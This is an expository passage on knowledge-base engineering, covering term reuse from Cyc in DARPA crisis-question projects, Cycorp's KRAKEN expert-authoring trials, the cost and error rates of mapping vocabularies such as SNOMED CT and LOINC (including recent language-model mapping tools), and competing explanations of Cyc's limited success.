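One conflict concerned how to represent support for terrorist attacks. The engineers could treat giving support as an event, with a concept called `supporting-terrorist-attack`, or as a relation, `supports`, between one action and another. Both are reasonable, but a query that uses the relation will not find support that somebody entered as an event. No program could decide which to keep, so the two groups met and chose the relation. The merged version then replaced the originals as the starting point for the second year, so nobody had to maintain a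 list of matching terms, which is necessary when two vocabularies remain in separate use.

In their final report, Chaudhri and colleagues predicted that merging would not be a bottleneck in future projects, because groups that reuse the same core theories would not give a term different meanings. That seems optimistic, since the two groups in this conflict were on the same team and agreed about what "support" meant, but still represented it differently. The suggestions in *Using Prior Knowledge* are more practical: a shared catalogue of names and a style guide for inventing new ones.

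### Two questions about Iran

One question SRI's system answered was whether Iran had launched ballistic missiles in wartime after the Shah fell in 1979. The engineers wrote the question as a search for an act that meets four conditions, with `?act` standing for the unknown act.

| Condition | Meaning | From Cyc | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(attack ?act)` | The act was an attack | | `attack` |
| `(performed-by ?act Iran)` | Iran carried it out | `performed-by` | `Iran`, presumably |
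| `(device-used ?act ballistic-missile)` | It involved a ballistic missile | `device-used` | `ballistic-missile` |
| `(starts-after-ending-of ?act reign-of-shah)` | It began after the Shah's reign ended | `starts-after-ending-of` | `reign-of-shah` |

The new concepts still benefited from Cyc's hierarchy. Cyc already recorded that an action can have a performer and a device, so when the engineers placed `attack` under Cyc's concept of a hostile social action, that single statement gave attacks both. They also placed `ballistic-missile` under Cyc's concept for weapons.

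To answer yes, the system also needs a record of a suitable event, such as one of Iran's missile attacks on Iraqi cities in the 1980s. Somebody has to enter the attack, who carried it out, the type of weapon and the date. Cyc can then use its relation for comparing times to establish that the attack came after the Shah's reign.

The formula leaves out the word "wartime" because the engineers translated "launched in wartime" as an attack, which is usually close enough. But the formula would include a missile strike in peacetime and exclude a test launch during a war. An engineer who reuses a good ontology still has to decide what a question means, so this part of the problem doesn't depend on the quality of Cyc's terms.

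Another question was what risks Iran could expect if it sponsored a terrorist attack in Saudi Arabia. The engineers used five relations. Cyc supplied three: one event causes another, an event harms somebody, and an event benefits somebody. SRI added relations for an action that makes another possible and an action that prevents another. It then wrote rules along these lines:

- If an action causes something that harms whoever performed the action, that harm is a risk of the action.
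- If an action prevents something that would have benefited whoever performed it, losing that benefit is also a risk.

Sponsoring terrorism violates international norms and may lead to sanctions, so the system could list sanctions as a risk for Iran. Cyc's terms helped SRI express these rules, but SRI had to write them itself.

### The reuse rate

If a task requires n terms and an existing knowledge base already supplies k of them, the reuse rate is k/n. The missile question has seven terms, and at least three came from Cyc:

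3 / 7 = 43 per cent.

The rate for SRI's whole knowledge base was much lower. Chaudhri and colleagues calculated it separately for structural statements, such as "a ballistic missile is a weapon", and for rules. The upper ontology already contained 22 per cent of the terms that the structural statements needed and 29 per cent of those that the rules needed. The figure for rules covers only their terms, because the upper ontology contained no rules for SRI to reuse. Cycorp had also given the participants a larger extract from Cyc that did contain rules, but SRI did not use them.

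The final report also compares SRI's finished knowledge base with its own earlier versions.

| Where the terms could come from | Structural statements | Rules | All assertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc's upper ontology | 22% | 29% | 16% |
| SRI's knowledge base after the first year | 18% | 33% | 21% |
| SRI's knowledge base just before the final test | 49% | 78% | 62% |

The text beside this table gives higher overall figures for SRI's own versions, about 35 and 80 per cent, and the report doesn't explain the difference. By either set of figures, SRI's latest version supplied far more of the necessary terms than Cyc did, as expected, since SRI had written it for the same test.

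Cohen, Chaudhri and colleagues (1999) had proposed this measure in *Does Prior Knowledge Facilitate the Development of Knowledge-Based Systems?* and applied it to the programme's first year. They found that some kinds of prior knowledge helped more than others, and that several factors affected how much engineers used it. SRI's figures suggest that knowledge of the same subject helps most. SRI's chemistry system in the Halo pilot is consistent with this, since it took little from a general library.

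Some general subjects did transfer completely. Chaudhri and colleagues report that Cyc had every term they needed for time and for paths, such as a pipeline from one place to another. For geography, it had "borders with" but not "eastern" or "western". It also had many of the kinds of action and interest they needed, and SRI had to define the rest. Time works the same way in a Gulf crisis as in a hospital or a factory, so a good representation of it can be reused in all of them.

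The reuse rate is a poor measure of the work saved. It gives a term such as "starts after the end of", which might appear in hundreds of questions, the same weight as the name of one pipeline. Good terms for time are also much harder to design than names for pipelines, so 16 per cent could understate what Cyc contributed. On the other hand, the rate leaves out the time engineers spend learning to use Cyc's terms and searching for them, including searches for terms Cyc doesn't have.

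A designer also can't easily raise the rate of reuse by making an ontology more general. *Practical Experiences in Trading Off Ontology Usability and Reusability* (1999) describes an ontology shared by several programs that planned air campaigns, and confirms that an ontology which suits one use very well is seldom equally good for several. A general concept such as "action" applies to every project but is of little use in any of them, whereas a specific one such as "ballistic missile" is very useful in a few.

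### Was it faster?

Chaudhri and colleagues concluded that building a knowledge base by reuse was feasible. They considered this more important than the exact percentages, especially because the ontology had not been designed for questions about international crises. The evidence supports their conclusion. But SRI did not test the project's original hypothesis that starting from existing knowledge would be faster. It published no comparison with a team that wrote the same knowledge base from scratch, so it is unknown whether the five steps saved more time than they took.

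SRI began the second year with 5,360 statements taken from the merged knowledge base and ended it with 22,902, so at least 17,500 were new. To write them faster, the engineers made templates for common kinds of rule. For example, someone could enter on one line that a country may impose sanctions to deter global threats. A program could turn this into two full rules, one for working out why a country imposed sanctions and another for predicting what a country with that interest might do. People who did not know logic could write such lines, and once the engineers had tested a template, new rules made from it needed no further debugging.

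Comparing the two teams' systems gives some indication of how much the rest of Cyc helped. In the 1998 evaluation, the organisers set 110 questions, let the teams improve their systems for four days, and repeated the questions along with a new but similar batch. They then changed the crisis scenario and repeated the process. Teknowledge's system, which had the full Cyc, answered more questions throughout. Before the scenario changed, about 60 to 70 per cent of each system's answers were completely right. After the change, Teknowledge's percentage was about 10 points higher than the other system's.

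We would expect this if general knowledge helps most when a system handles unfamiliar material, and it is better evidence for Lenat's hypothesis than anything in the Halo pilot. But it is only one comparison, and the teams also had different software and engineers. Cycorp may have been referring to this programme when it said that Cyc outscored all its rivals combined in a Pentagon test that summer. If so, the claim is hard to reconcile with the fairly close official scores on the crisis questions.

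Reuse also depends on whether engineers want to do it. Chaudhri and colleagues observed that knowledge engineers prefer their own representations to other people's, even when using their own adds nothing to the system. They contrasted this with software, which people routinely reuse if it is well packaged and its function is clear. A programmer can call a sorting function without knowing how it works, but an engineer who reuses Cyc's concept of an action has to know what Cyc counts as an action, because that definition applies to every new entry placed under it. *An Experiment in Ontology Reuse*, which describes a separate project, also concludes that reuse is far from automatic and takes significant effort from the engineer.

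### Letting subject experts extend Cyc

DARPA's next programme, Rapid Knowledge Formation, tried to reduce the need for engineers by funding tools that let specialists who knew no logic add their own knowledge. Cycorp's tool was called KRAKEN. The company's final report, *KRAKEN* (Matthews, 2004), describes three years of trials.

KRAKEN asked questions in English and tried to turn the answers into CycL. If a user asked whether Americans eat dogs, for example, it might ask whether "dogs" meant the animals or hot dogs, and then whether the question was about all Americans or only some. It also used Cyc's existing knowledge to generate further questions about what the user was describing.

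In the first trial, in molecular biology, four experts wrote only three rules in several weeks, all of mediocre quality. Many of the tools reflected the way knowledge engineers think, and Matthews suspects that the experts often did not know what to try next. The tools for writing rules and questions had users describe particular individuals, as if telling a story, but biologists mostly wanted to describe kinds of thing, such as a type of cell.

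After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the programme switched to military planning. Two military experts spent a week describing two battle plans and entered 489 facts, from which Cyc inferred another 850. They entered 10.87 facts an hour, just above the target of 10, which implies 45 hours of work. If the two experts worked together throughout, each contributed only about five facts an hour.

They also wrote ten rules in the five days, or one per expert per day. Three of the new rules worked together:

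- If a plan attacks two battalions of an enemy brigade, it attacks the brigade.
- If a unit has the task of attacking an enemy unit, it is responsible for that enemy unit.
- If no friendly unit is responsible for some enemy unit, the plan is open to criticism.

With these rules, Cyc could detect when a plan left an enemy brigade unopposed. The last rule makes a closed-world assumption, so if somebody forgets to enter an assignment, Cyc will report a flaw in a sound plan.

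Kerry Hines, a retired lieutenant colonel who took part, listed three difficulties. Military doctrine consists largely of platitudes such as "achieve surprise", and the experts had to turn these into something measurable. They also had to learn how to break a rule into pieces that KRAKEN would accept. Finally, some of Cyc's military knowledge was missing or wrong, which they generally discovered by trial and error. Starting from a large knowledge base therefore helped the experts but also gave them extra work.

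Hines also thought that a rule on its own needed too many conditions for anyone to list or check. Military analysts avoid this problem by settling one question at a time and taking the earlier answers for granted. MYCIN's experts had left out conditions for much the same reason. For the third year, Cycorp built a tool in which experts drew their reasoning as a flowchart, and Cyc interpreted each question in light of the earlier ones.

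Three experts used the tool to describe how to judge what can be observed from a piece of terrain. They completed most of the chart over two weeks, in six sessions averaging four to five hours. A Cycorp ontologist then had to connect the parts that different experts had drawn and add a few missing steps. Matthews considered the tool much faster and more intuitive than the previous year's, but both were Cycorp products. *Experimental Evaluation of Subject Matter Expert-Oriented Knowledge Base Authoring Tools* (Schrag, Pool and colleagues, 2022), a paper mainly about experimental design, describes a better comparison, in which professional knowledge engineers wrote knowledge bases to the same specification as the subject experts.

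Over the whole programme, Cycorp added more than 133,000 assertions and nearly 4,000 concepts to Cyc. At 10.87 assertions an hour, adding the assertions would have taken more than 12,000 hours, or about six person-years. The experts spent far less time than that in the trials, so most of the assertions probably came from Cycorp's staff or from automatic methods.

One question from the flowchart shows why somebody still had to check the experts' work. An expert wanted to find high ground more than 0.25 and at most 18 kilometres from the route of an advancing force. Cyc's translation of the query back into English asked for places where 18 kilometres is less than or equal to the distance, which literally means only ground at least 18 kilometres away. The mistake may have been in the English and not in the underlying query. Matthews doesn't mention the mistake, and prints the sentence as an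 example of clumsy wording that the experts could still understand.

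## Mapping one vocabulary to another and keeping the map current

SRI and Stanford could merge their knowledge bases because both groups were willing to give up their original versions. A hospital usually can't do that. Its doctors record diagnoses in their own terms, the health ministry wants them in an international code, and neither side can drop its vocabulary. So the hospital keeps both and records which terms correspond. Each recorded correspondence is called a mapping, or link, and a set of links between two vocabularies is called a map.

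A map between two vocabularies lets people use one system's entries in another, which should take less work than entering them again. But a link can be wrong from the start, or stop working when either vocabulary changes.

### Why terms seldom match one to one

*Mapping Ontologies into Cyc* (Reed and Lenat, 2002) describes fifteen years of linking outside vocabularies to Cyc and lists the differences that had to be handled, in order of difficulty. In the easiest case, the two vocabularies have different names for the same concept. For example, a US government standard for place codes lists a county in New Zealand as NZ86, while Cyc calls it `Waikohu-CountyNewZealand`. A single link is enough to match the two names.

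Concepts can also overlap without being the same. The US National Library of Medicine has a heading "Mesenteric Veins", for the veins that drain the intestines. Cycorp linked it to Cyc's concept for just one of them, the inferior mesenteric vein. Someone who follows this link from Cyc to find articles about that vein will also find articles about the others.

Two vocabularies may represent the same facts in different structures. A database might record that John gave Mary a book as a relation between three things, gave(John, Mary, book), while Cyc has a separate entry for the act of giving. Matching the word "gave" to a Cyc term would not convert one form into the other. The mapping has to be a rule stating that for every line in the database, there is an act of giving with that line's giver, recipient and object.

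The hardest differences to map are in the logic. The Leeds program for abdominal pain calculated with probabilities, whereas most Cyc assertions are true by default. Suppose 70 per cent of patients with appendicitis have a certain symptom. Entering this in Cyc as "patients with appendicitis have the symptom", true by default, loses the percentage, which the Leeds program needs for its calculation.

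Exact matches between two vocabularies can be a small minority. *A Multilingual Lexico-Semantic Database and Ontology*, by Bond, Fellbaum and colleagues, gives the counts for SUMO, a hand-written ontology that researchers linked by hand to all of WordNet. Only 4,568 of the 115,261 links, or 4 per cent, join a synset to a SUMO concept with the same meaning. About 87 per cent join the synset to a more general concept, partly because SUMO has only about 22,000 terms while WordNet has more than 117,000 synsets.

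A term can lack a single equivalent even when the target vocabulary is larger. *Experiences mapping a legacy interface terminology to SNOMED CT* describes mapping 2,002 terms from an older clinical system to SNOMED CT, a larger, international vocabulary for patient records. Only 302 terms had a single equivalent concept. Another 1,208 could be expressed exactly, but only by combining concepts. For "post-ictal psychosis", the mappers had to join "psychotic disorder" to "post-ictal state", the period after a seizure.

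### What Cycorp linked to Cyc

Cyc has one relation to link synonymous concepts and another to link concepts that overlap. Cycorp's staff also used the overlap relation when they were unsure how two concepts were related. The table shows how much of five outside vocabularies they had linked by 2002.

| Vocabulary | Content | Links |
|---|---|---|
| FIPS 10-4 | Codes for countries and their regions | 3,418 |
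| MeSH | Medical subject headings | 252 |
| SENSUS | 70,000 general terms, mostly from WordNet | 201 |
| WordNet 1.6 | English words and phrases | over 12,000 |
| Open Directory | Over 400,000 topics for websites | over 10,000, later removed |

The place codes were the simplest to map, because staff could easily see which places Cyc lacked and create them. At the other extreme, they linked only 0.3 per cent of SENSUS. The WordNet links covered about one in eight of Cyc's roughly 100,000 terms, so a program looking for a Cyc concept's WordNet synset would usually have found no link.

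When staff linked the inferior mesenteric vein to Cyc, they also entered that it is a path along which things normally travel in one direction, so Cyc could apply its general knowledge of paths to blood flow. But people had to add such assertions, and Reed and Lenat write that the work had so far required trained ontologists talking with subject experts. Most of the work took place in the middle and lower levels of the ontology, where specialist terms attach to existing concepts. SRI likewise found that the upper ontology supplied only a small share of the terms its project needed.

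Cyc's knowledge could catch some bad links. A program that extracted names from text had labelled "Algerian" as a place. In Cyc's lexicon, the word meant a person from Algeria. Cyc's hierarchy classes a person as a living thing and a country as an organisation, and so as man-made. Nothing can be both, so Cyc rejected the link. The check works only when a link breaks a rule that somebody has entered, so it would probably not catch a link to the wrong vein.

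### Links that stopped working

A commercial sponsor paid Cycorp to link Cyc to the Open Directory, a catalogue of websites arranged by topic and edited by volunteers. Cycorp wrote a program that took its staff through the topics one by one, and they chose existing Cyc terms for each topic or created new ones. They linked more than 10,000 topics, about 2.5 per cent of the directory.

Meanwhile the directory's editors kept adding and rearranging topics. Cyc's links pointed to each topic's identifier, but the editors did not preserve identifiers when they reorganised a category. Suppose topic 5127 was "maple syrup", and an editor moved it from "trees" to "food", where it became 88310. Cyc's link would still point to 5127, and somebody at Cycorp would have to find the topic's new identifier. The more links Cycorp added, the more might need repair. Reed and Lenat write that the burden "ultimately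 proved insurmountable". Cycorp removed the links and intended to restore them only if a customer needed them and a program could maintain them automatically.

Permanent identifiers would have prevented much of this work, because a topic that has only moved still means the same thing. WordNet has a similar fault. Cyc's concept of a shopping mall points to noun number 03144979 in WordNet 1.6, which is the position of the synset's line in the file, counted in characters from the start. If an editor adds one word to a definition near the top of the file, every synset below it gets a new number in the next release.

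Cycorp kept its WordNet links because a program converted the numbers from one version to the next. Conversion works less well when the meanings have changed too. Bond and colleagues combined wordnets for 22 languages that were linked to different versions of Princeton's. In version 1.6, one sense of "leg" is a section of a journey. Version 3.0 keeps that sense and adds one for the distance a sailing vessel covers on a single tack. The old links do not record which of the two a translator meant. Bond and colleagues moved all the translations to the more likely sense and left the sailing sense without any.

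### Near matches treated as exact

People who publish data on the web can connect two entries with a standard link called "same as", which means that whatever is true of one entry must also be true of the other. Cycorp published OpenCyc with these links to other collections, including DBpedia, which takes its entries from Wikipedia.

Two links between vocabularies can each look reasonable on their own but produce an error when a program combines them. For example, Cyc has one concept for Ireland the nation and another for Ireland the island. Suppose an encyclopedia has a single entry, "Ireland", and one person links it to the nation while another links it to the island. If both links mean "same as", a program will treat the nation and the island as the same thing. Belfast is on the island, so the program can wrongly infer that Belfast belongs to the Republic of Ireland.

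Halpin, Hayes and colleagues examined a random sample of these links in *When owl:sameAs isn't the Same* (2010) and found that publishers often used them for entries that were only similar or closely related. OpenCyc was particularly prone to such mismatches because Cyc separates concepts that an encyclopedia treats in one article.

Near matches are also hard to recognise. *Combining and Standardizing Large-Scale, Practical Ontologies for Machine Translation and Other Uses* (Hovy, 1998) describes a program that compared the 4,790 concepts of one ontology with the 6,768 most general ones in SENSUS. It scored each pair on their names, their definitions and their positions in the two hierarchies. The name scoring was crude enough to give "cuisine" and "limousine" points for sharing their last four letters. Of the 883 suggested matches that a person checked, 244 were right (28 per cent), 256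 were near misses and 383 were wrong.

Some pairs of terms looked right until the checker compared the hierarchies. Both ontologies had "library", but one classed it as a collection of documents and the other as a building. Both also had "archipelago", which SENSUS classed as dry land and the other as a sea. If a "same as" link connected the two entries, a program could infer that an archipelago is both dry land and a sea.

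Newer software is much better at finding related terms, but it can still mistake a related term for an equivalent one. *The Science Data Lake* (2026) reports on a program that turns each term into a list of numbers, so that terms with similar meanings get similar lists. All 50 of the closest pairs checked were equivalent. In the next band, which the project called high quality, only 51 of 100 pairs were equivalent, and the other 49 were just related.

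Chaining maps saves work but compounds their errors. Linking ten vocabularies directly to one another takes 45 maps, while linking each of them to a central vocabulary takes ten. But a term then has to pass through two maps to get from one vocabulary to another. If each map gives the right term 80 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, two in a row give it only 64 per cent of the time.

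*Mapping of UK Biobank clinical codes* measured how much is lost when Read codes are converted to ICD-10. Read codes are an older British system for family doctors' records, and ICD-10 is the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. Automatic conversion through a third vocabulary, SNOMED CT, gave imprecise or missing results 65.9 per cent of the time. With hand-checked SNOMED CT codes, the figure was still 48.2 per cent. A direct map from Read to ICD-10 left 31 per cent of results imprecise or incorrect.

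### Ten minutes a term

The best figures on the labour of mapping come from medicine. SNOMED CT has more than 200,000 concepts, according to the Bennett Institute (2026), and ICD-10 has about 14,000 codes. Doctors need SNOMED CT's detail, while governments use ICD-10 to count deaths and often to pay hospitals. In 2008 the World Health Organization and the organisation that owns SNOMED CT began a joint map between the two vocabularies.

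Fung and Xu (2012), in *Synergism between the Mapping Projects*, explain why pairing terms one to one is not enough. A urinary infection caused by E. coli needs two ICD-10 codes, one for the infection and one for the bacterium. Sleep apnoea has one code for newborns and another for everyone else, so the map needs a rule that checks the patient's age. Such rules make the map itself a small hand-built knowledge base.

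Trained mappers took an average of ten minutes per concept. Two of them worked on each concept separately, and the project accepted a result only if they agreed. A third specialist reviewed the rest. For the 20,000 concepts in the first phase, the two separate rounds would take

20,000 × 2 × 10 minutes ≈ 6,700 hours,

or more than three years for one person, before anyone had settled a disagreement. Giannangelo and Millar, in *Mapping SNOMED CT to ICD-10*, report nearly the same speed for this project, 6.5 concepts an hour. They also record that it was originally meant to cover 9,800 concepts. After the first thousand, the team had to change how it handled ICD-10's exclusions, and the new procedure took in narrower concepts as well, which doubled the total.

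Where a reliable older map existed, it reduced the work from two mappings per concept to an average of 1.3. Fung and Xu also wrote a program that used the finished ICD-10 links to suggest links to the American version, which has 68,000 codes. Its suggestions matched the published American map 77 per cent of the time.

In 63 of the 100 mismatches they reviewed, the American version had a more detailed code that the program could not have derived. In 29, the two projects had interpreted a term differently. For example, neither index listed "allodynia" (pain from something that does not normally hurt), and the projects chose different codes for it. The Bennett Institute describes even the finished ICD-10 map as something to use together with the patient's record and clinical judgement.

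Each hospital has to link its own laboratory test names to LOINC before a shared rule, such as an Arden Syntax module, can find a potassium result by its LOINC code. *A Multi-User Terminology Mapping Toolbox* (Mate, Seuchter and colleagues, 2021) describes this work at the university hospital in Erlangen, Germany. One expert mapped 9,970 local terms in about six months of full-time work, or roughly 1,000 hours at ten terms an hour. Laboratory staff then had to check the links, and 22 staff members had approved 5,721 of them by July 2020.

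An earlier project at the same hospital had gone six times as fast, mapping 60 terms an hour, according to *Mapping Local Laboratory Interface Terms to LOINC* (Zunner, Bürkle and colleagues, 2013). It used software that suggested codes, but it also had only about 2,000 terms to map. Some terms are much harder to map than others. The Erlangen expert needed less than a minute for "glucose in serum", but for some antibodies had to read the literature or ask the laboratory. Canada Health Infoway's *Lessons Learned* gives a rule of thumb that 70 per cent of tests take 30 per cent of the time. By that rule, each remaining test takes on average more than five times as long as an easy one, so an estimate based on the most common tests will be far too low.

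Two people who map the same terms often choose differently. In *Developing a SNOMED CT–Based Value Set to Document Symptoms and Diagnoses*, two mappers differed on 139 of 827 terms (17 per cent). In *Visibility of Community Nursing Within an Administrative Health Classification System*, two coders at first disagreed on 53 per cent of 187 nursing concepts, partly because they understood words such as "counselling" and "advising" differently. Both pairs resolved their differences by discussion. A hospital that can afford only one mapper will not know which links a second mapper would have questioned.

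The map needs upkeep because laboratories introduce new tests and LOINC adds new codes. After the first Erlangen project, the hospital had no routine for mapping new or changed tests, and the later expert had to go through the old links again. *LOINC implementation approaches in academic medical research centers* reports a survey of American research centres in which nearly half of the 19 respondents had no specific budget for updates, and three did no routine updates. Another 45 centres did not reply, and they may well be less active than those that did.

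### What language models change

Language models can do much of the searching. Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Evaluation of SNOMED CT Automated Mapping Tool*, tested a system based on GPT-4o at nine South Korean university hospitals. The tool translates Korean terms into English and suggests SNOMED CT concepts for each. The average time per term fell from 10 minutes to 2.4. At that speed, the double mapping of 20,000 concepts would take 1,600 hours instead of 6,700. However, staff still mapped 70 per cent of the terms manually, and the company that makes the tool led the study.

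The tool's first suggestion was right for 60 to 73 per cent of terms when it used only SNOMED CT's own descriptions. Park and colleagues then added links that staff at the other hospitals had already confirmed. Reusing these links raised accuracy above 97 per cent at two of the four hospital networks, probably because those two used the same record system and therefore many of the same terms. At the other two, accuracy reached only 65 to 81 per cent.

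The number of possible codes matters even more. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Laboratory Terminology Standardization for Semantic Interoperability*, linked test names from a Chinese and an American hospital to LOINC. Their system works in four steps:

1. It translates the name into English if necessary.
2. It retrieves the codes whose descriptions are closest to the name, along with some background on the test.
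3. It has a language model choose a code five times and takes the most frequent choice.
4. It checks that the code exists, and tries again if it does not.

With DeepSeek-V3 as the model, the system was right 90 per cent of the time when choosing from 1,487 common codes. With all 104,054 LOINC codes, it was right 41 per cent of the time on the Chinese names and 39 per cent on the American ones. The retrieval step is essential. When the researchers gave GPT-4o no candidate codes, it was right for only 26 and 21 per cent of the names.

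On the Chinese data, the system did better on rare tests (93 per cent) than on common ones (85 per cent). A common test such as potassium has nearly identical codes for serum, plasma and whole blood, while a rare test often has a more distinctive name. Sample type also caused most of the disagreements between the two graduate students who prepared the answer key. They agreed on only 63.4 per cent of the tests, and a senior physician decided the rest.

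In one of the more serious mistakes, the system translated the Chinese for "mucus threads in urine" as a term about protein, and then chose the code for protein in urine. The final check could not catch this because it tests only whether a code exists.

Other evaluations give broadly similar scores. *Large language models as medical code selectors* (2026) had 33 models choose codes for 437 Brazilian Portuguese expressions from a list of search results. Ten of the models scored above 0.85 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong and missed codes. In *LLM-Assisted Discovery of Typed Semantic Links for Ontology Network Construction* (2026), experts accepted 85 per cent of the links GPT-4o proposed within a scientific field and 75 per cent of those between fields. GPT-4o also wrote a justification for each link, but some wrong links had plausible justifications, so a reviewer who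 read only the justifications would accept those links.

Models also still wrongly match concepts that share a name. *Consistency Is Not Coherence* (2026) tested a small open model on 12 links between upper ontologies. The model got six right, and a version with extra training on one of the ontologies got seven. Both versions linked "event" in one ontology to "event" in another, although the word has a different meaning in each. Twelve links is a very small sample, but the mistake is much like the one Hovy's checker had to watch for with "library" in 1998.

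GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both date from 2024, so current models would probably score higher. Researchers have begun to use newer ones. *OntologyAligner* (2026), for example, uses GPT-5.6 Sol to choose from 20 retrieved candidates. But *OntoAligner-Ensemble* (2026), whose tests included GPT-5.4 Nano, found that no single method was best on every task. When matching mouse and human anatomy, a simple baseline found more of the correct links than the language-model methods did.

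Some errors come from missing information that even a better model cannot infer from the name alone. According to *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units* (2026), every LOINC code combines six attributes, including the substance measured and the type of sample, and a hospital seldom records all six in one place. If a hospital lists a test only as "potassium", somebody has to find out whether the laboratory uses serum or plasma. In Erlangen, the expert could open a chart of past results for each test or telephone the laboratory. A model with access to the same records could also use the charts.

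Wu and colleagues expect experts to confirm suggested codes instead of searching for them. This is much quicker, but the experts still have to look at every term. If a system with 90 per cent accuracy mapped Erlangen's 9,970 terms, about 1,000 of the links would be wrong, and most of those would be indistinguishable from the correct ones.

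## Competing explanations of Cyc's record

Lenat expected Cyc to start learning by reading in the 1990s. After some 2,000 person-years of work, people still had to enter or check its knowledge. Cyc's critics and defenders disagree about why. Some say Cyc contained too little knowledge, and others say common sense can't be written down as sentences. Others blame the narrow viewpoint of the people who wrote the entries, the decision to write knowledge by hand, or Cycorp's secrecy.

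### Too little knowledge, or too early

Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, one of the creators of DENDRAL, argued for more knowledge in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), which they expanded into a journal article in 1991. Their main evidence was DENDRAL. In one problem, DENDRAL had to find the structure of a compound with the formula C₂₀H₄₃N, whose atoms can be connected in 42,867,912 ways. General chemistry and rules for reading a mass spectrum reduced the number to about a million, and rules for reading a second kind of measurement reduced it to one, so the program didn't need a clever search method.

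In "On the Thresholds of Knowledge", Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum concluded that a program's power comes mainly from what it knows. They also proposed that intelligence needs no undiscovered method of reasoning, because a reasoning strategy is itself knowledge that someone can enter into a knowledge base.

"On the Thresholds of Knowledge" argues that people should enter knowledge by hand until a program can learn from text faster than they can type. People add knowledge at a fairly steady rate, whereas a program should learn faster the more it already knows. On this view, AM and EURISKO stopped making discoveries because they knew far too little to learn quickly.

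This argument can be used to excuse any disappointment before the crossover, so it matters how much knowledge the crossover requires. Lenat and Feigenbaum put the total at a little under a million frames (entries for single concepts) and supported this figure with separate estimates. An encyclopedia has about 30,000 articles, which makes 900,000 frames at 30 per article. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky guessed that people form four long-term memories an hour while growing up, which makes 800,000 over 200,000 hours. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought a program might need only 20 to 50 per cent of the total. They estimated that the work would take about two person-centuries, $50 million and ten years.

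Liu estimates that the project eventually used ten times that labour and four times that money. *The Index and the Mechanical Mind*, a humanities study of Cyc, puts Cyc's size at over 800,000 terms, and a term is roughly what the 1987 paper called a frame. If Cyc failed because it had too little knowledge, then the original estimate was much too low. It may well have been, since it rested on guesses about human memory. But unless supporters of this explanation give a new figure, it can't be disproved, because they can always say that Cyc needed more knowledge.

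The economist Robin Hanson defended Lenat's reasoning during a debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about how suddenly machine intelligence might improve. Yudkowsky admired EURISKO and had said that Lenat wrote it "before he started wasting his life on Cyc". In *I Heart Cyc* (2008), Hanson replied that people who admired EURISKO should take seriously what Lenat had learned from it, that programs learn slowly because they know so little. He accepted that Cyc could be criticized for its language, choice of material and secrecy, but thought any project of that size would be open to criticism.

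Hanson also predicted that if knowledge mattered as much as Lenat believed, serious AI projects would import Cyc's knowledge and translate it into their own formats, because no other source was nearly as large or broad.

Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost nothing to import. He proposed replacing every English name in a program with a meaningless code to see what the program could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well. Cyc might still count and check simple logic, but Yudkowsky called nearly everything else in it "fake knowledge". He added that Cyc couldn't reason with probabilities, make decisions, sense or act. Hanson answered that people would fail the same test, since nobody could hold a conversation if every word were replaced with a random one.

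The renaming test is less damaging to Cyc than it sounds. Lenat's own team renamed the terms of a medical rule in 1985 to show how little an expert system understands. Cyc's inference engine also draws the same conclusions whatever its symbols are called, and the more assertions a symbol appears in, the fewer things it could plausibly stand for. But the test does show how much Cyc relied on its users. Unlike Deep Blue's moves, which win games whether or not anyone interprets them, Cyc's answers are useful only to a person or program that can connect the symbols to the world.

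Hanson's prediction failed, since today's leading AI systems did not grow out of Cyc's knowledge base. By 2011 Hanson was suggesting that Cyc might have too little content, or that "perhaps Lenat sought the wrong content or format". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of both men's forecasts, judges that Yudkowsky was clearly right about Cyc. It also finds that Hanson was right on the more general question of where progress would come from. He had expected it to come from running old methods on much more hardware, while Yudkowsky had expected better algorithms. Hanson and Lenat were also right that capable systems would need to know a great deal, as language models do, but wrong that people would have to enter the first part of that knowledge by hand.

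The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks Cyc came too early. In a tribute after Lenat's death in 2023, he called it a pioneering experiment "that never fully gelled", neither a success nor a failure. He expects it to look more important as AI advances, because machines still need some reliable way to represent common sense. That forecast doesn't explain why Cyc did worse in the Halo pilot than two smaller hand-built systems of the same period.

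### Common sense as a skill

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, had criticised AI since the 1960s. *Semantic Encyclopedias and Boolean Dreams* (Provo, 2022) collects his objections to Cyc and those of several other critics. Dreyfus held that the background knowledge people rely on consists mostly of "skills for dealing with things and people" rather than facts. For example, most adults know how far to stand from a stranger in a queue, but few could state the distance, which changes with the country, the crowd and the weather. Dreyfus thought people acquire such knowledge through practice, and that it never existed as rules that somebody could write down.

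In a 1991 reply to Lenat and Feigenbaum, the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith argued that a statement's meaning depends on who is using it and for what purpose. A customer would take "The shop is open" to mean that they can buy something, but a builder might take it to mean that the front wall is missing. Smith thought Cyc's entries fixed meanings as though nobody in particular was using them. He suggested keeping the English articles that Cyc's staff were working from and using the formal entries as an index to them. As Provo points out, this proposal anticipated web search engines.

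Lenat and Feigenbaum had already conceded some of this, accepting that their approach did not suit perception and movement. Cyc would only have to describe such activities well enough to understand people doing them. For example, it would need to contain the knowledge that a cyclist who stops will probably put a foot down, but it would not have to ride a bicycle.

Lenat and his colleague Guha gave another answer in 1993, in a response, quoted by Hanson, to reviewers of their book. They described Cyc as an engineering project to build a store of knowledge that many programs could use, and wrote that it "is not an experiment whose sole purpose is to test a hypothesis". They said that the bottleneck in AI was content, and that they had changed Cyc's language only when new content would not fit. This is a fair answer to Smith, because engineers can build a useful reference work without settling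 what meaning is.

It is harder to reconcile with what the same two men had written three years earlier. In *CYC: A Case Study in Ontological Engineering*, the philosopher Jack Copeland quotes them as saying that if the project failed, it might show "whether the symbolic paradigm is flawed and if so, how". Copeland doubted this, because the project might collapse simply from the difficulty of the task, and then nobody would learn whether its basic assumptions were true.

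Microtheories later dealt with part of Smith's complaint. The informatics scholar Hamid Ekbia, who took a Cycorp training course in 2002, welcomed them. But he thought the most serious problem remained, which was how to tell what context an assertion belongs in.

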